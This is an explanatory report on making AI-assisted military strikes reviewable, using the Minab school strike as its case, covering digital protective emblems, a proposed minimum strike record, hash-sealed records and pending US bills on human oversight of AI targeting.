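
A red cross painted on a hospital's roof shows pilots that the building is protected, but it can't mark the hospital's computer systems. Since 2020, the International Committee of the Red Cross has been working with universities and engineers on a digital emblem for the servers and networks of medical services and aid groups. The emblem would be a small piece of data that software can find and read, with a cryptographic signature that identifies who issued it. Attackers should be able to look for it without revealing that they are looking, since otherwise they would have a reason not to check.

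The emblem is meant to protect against cyberattacks and would not by itself have stopped a missile, but a similar signed mark could be attached to a clinic's entry on a map. Targeting software could then verify that a health ministry or the Red Cross had vouched for the location on a given date, which would make it harder to pass off a missile store as a hospital. The signature could not prove that no fighters were inside.

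At Minab, a digital red cross emblem might have protected the clinic next door but not the school, because the law reserves the red cross for medical services and a few other uses. Schools would need a separate register. A digital emblem also makes a site easier to find, including for criminals who extort money from hospitals.

### A minimum record for each strike

Notification and emblems add to what an attacker should know. To find out what the attacker did with that knowledge, a reviewer would need a record made at the time, with at least these entries.

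| Entry | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Target database version and the site's function code | Whether the label was already wrong when staff began work on the target |
| Date of the last image examined | Whether a newer image would have shown a change |
| No-strike check, with the list version, time and result | Whether the site was missing from the list or someone overrode it |
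| AI suggestion and confidence score | Whether software proposed the target, ranked it or only displayed it |
| Human changes, including dismissed alerts | Whether anyone disagreed with the software or bypassed a warning |
| Time spent on the review | Whether reviewers could have consulted anything outside the file |
| Name and rank of the approver, with the time | Who made the decision and whether they had the authority |

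For the Minab school, if the leaked accounts are right, these entries would show a military code, old imagery, no match on the no-strike list, and an age warning that somebody set aside. They would also show who set it aside. In al-Rawi's case, the fourth entry alone would have been enough to answer the reporters' question.

Some entries can mislead. A confidence score of 91% may mean only that the software is fairly sure it has found a building, so the record has to specify what the score refers to. Reviewers can easily inflate the time spent on a review by leaving a file open, so a log of which images and documents they opened would be more informative.

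Staff should not have to enter most of this by hand. The Maven Smart System already displays the intelligence and routes requests for approval, so it could save nearly all of these entries automatically. This matters most for dynamic targets, when staff have no time to fill in a form. A record written the next morning would also be less reliable, particularly if staff had learned overnight that children were killed.

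### How a sealed fingerprint works

A reviewer who obtains a strike record a year later needs to know that nobody rewrote it after the strike. Investigators already use hashes to show that a saved video has not changed, and a military could do the same with its records.

A simplified example uses part of the strike record, written as numbers, for the clinic in the army depot, which the database still lists as an office. The calculation starts at zero. For each number, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number, divides by 9,973 and keeps only the remainder. The last column shows the results if someone later changes the age of the image from 410 days to 41.

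| Number added | Total, original record | Total, altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Database version: 318 | 318 | 318 |
| Age of last image in days: 410 (altered to 41) | 295 | 9,899 |
| No-strike matches: 0 | 9,145 | 7,679 |
| AI confidence: 91 | 4,342 | 8,761 |
| Minutes of review: 7 | 4,960 | 2,327 |
| Secret number: 4,071 | **8,236** | **6,397** |

Before the strike, the command sends the fingerprint 8,236 to an outside body, which notes when it arrived. The military keeps the record and the secret number. If a reviewer later receives the altered record and repeats the calculation, the result is 6,397 instead of 8,236, which shows that the record was changed.

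This toy version is easy to cheat. A forger who also changed the secret number to 5,910 would get 8,236 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records that produce the same result.

Without the secret number, an enemy could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible combination of entries and look for a match. With 1,000 possible database versions, 1,000 image ages, two no-strike results, 100 confidence scores and 60 review times, an ordinary computer could try all 12 billion combinations. A real secret number would be far longer than four digits.

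Publishing one fingerprint per strike would reveal how many strikes a force was carrying out. The command could instead combine the fingerprints in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single fingerprint was left to publish for the whole day. With 1,024 strikes, this takes ten rounds. To prove later that one record was among them, the command would show that record and ten other fingerprints, one from each round, without revealing the contents of the other 1,023 records.

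#### Why the record could still be wrong

As with a saved video, a matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the record, but not that the record was true. In the clinic's case, "no-strike matches: 0" accurately reflected a list that was missing the clinic, and the fingerprint would still match. It would also match if an officer had entered seven minutes for a review that took ten seconds.

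Sealing a record also does not prove that it was complete. A command could fail to seal any record of an embarrassing strike, or could leave out a phone call in which an analyst objected. Consecutive serial numbers would make some gaps visible. A reviewer could also compare the records with outside monitors' strike counts and with weapons stocks. For example, a destroyer that fired 20 Tomahawks should have records for all 20. These checks would not recover a conversation that nobody wrote down.

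### Secrecy and the choice of reviewer

Militaries have serious reasons besides protecting informants not to publish strike records. An enemy who learned which images analysts had used could work out when satellites pass overhead. One who learned the minimum confidence score could practice hiding vehicles until the software missed them.

Sealing the records avoids most of these risks because outsiders receive only the fingerprint. But someone outside the chain of command still has to read the records, or the fingerprints would protect files that nobody checks.

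The inspector general is the most practical reviewer in the United States. The office has cleared staff, its 2021 review covered Central Command's targeting, and in May 2026 it announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and strikes targets (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026)). But it cannot make the department accept its recommendations, as the dispute over the harm policy shows, and ProPublica lists the firing of inspectors general among the Trump administration's changes. Because the government can dismiss inspectors general, they will find it hard to persuade a foreign public of their findings.

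Congress has more power because it controls the budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. Members of Congress can read classified files, but their parties gain or lose from what the files contain.

International reviewers would be more independent but have less access. The Red Cross regularly discusses suspected violations with militaries in private. Militaries talk to it because it keeps those discussions confidential, so it could not easily publish its findings. Additional Protocol I created a standing fact-finding commission, but it needs the consent of the states involved, and the United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty.

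Dividing the work between two bodies would reduce how much either one has to be trusted. An international organization could hold the fingerprints, which it would be unable to read. Each year, the inspector general could open a random sample of records, along with those for every strike that monitors had linked to civilian deaths. The random sample would include strikes nobody had complained about, so it would show how often the checks worked as well as how they failed. The inspector general could then publish totals, such as the share of targets with images older than 90 days, without naming any sites.

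### What US law requires and what Congress has proposed

The closest existing rule is the law on civilian casualty policy that the inspector general cited. It calls for uniform standards for recording data on civilian harm, a duty that mostly begins after a strike. It does not require records of what software suggested or what staff checked before it.

Several bills from 2026 would go further, but none had become law by early December. The HALO Act comes closest to requiring the minimum record. According to MeriTalk, it would require the Pentagon to keep records of decision-making and target selection for review after an attack. But its rules are written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, and a Tomahawk aimed at a building that software had suggested might not count as one.

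A bipartisan House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, the official target database could have served as that source, but the error came from that database. The bill would do more good if it required a source independent of the one the AI had used. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Office of Representative Beyer, 2026), probably the same bill, would also make the Pentagon report how far the new procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. That would not measure how many mistakes the procedures caught.

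The House committee's version of the annual defense bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems used for mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository could omit a strike like Minab if officials decided that the software had worked as designed and only the data was bad.

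A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior officials to approve the use of AI in lethal targeting and to notify Congress, Responsible Statecraft reports. That would create a record of the decision to adopt a system but not of the individual strikes it contributed to.

The Senate committee's bill also calls for the unredacted investigation into civilian harm in Minab, and all supporting documents, to be sent to the armed services committees of both chambers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The public and the families in Minab would not necessarily see them.
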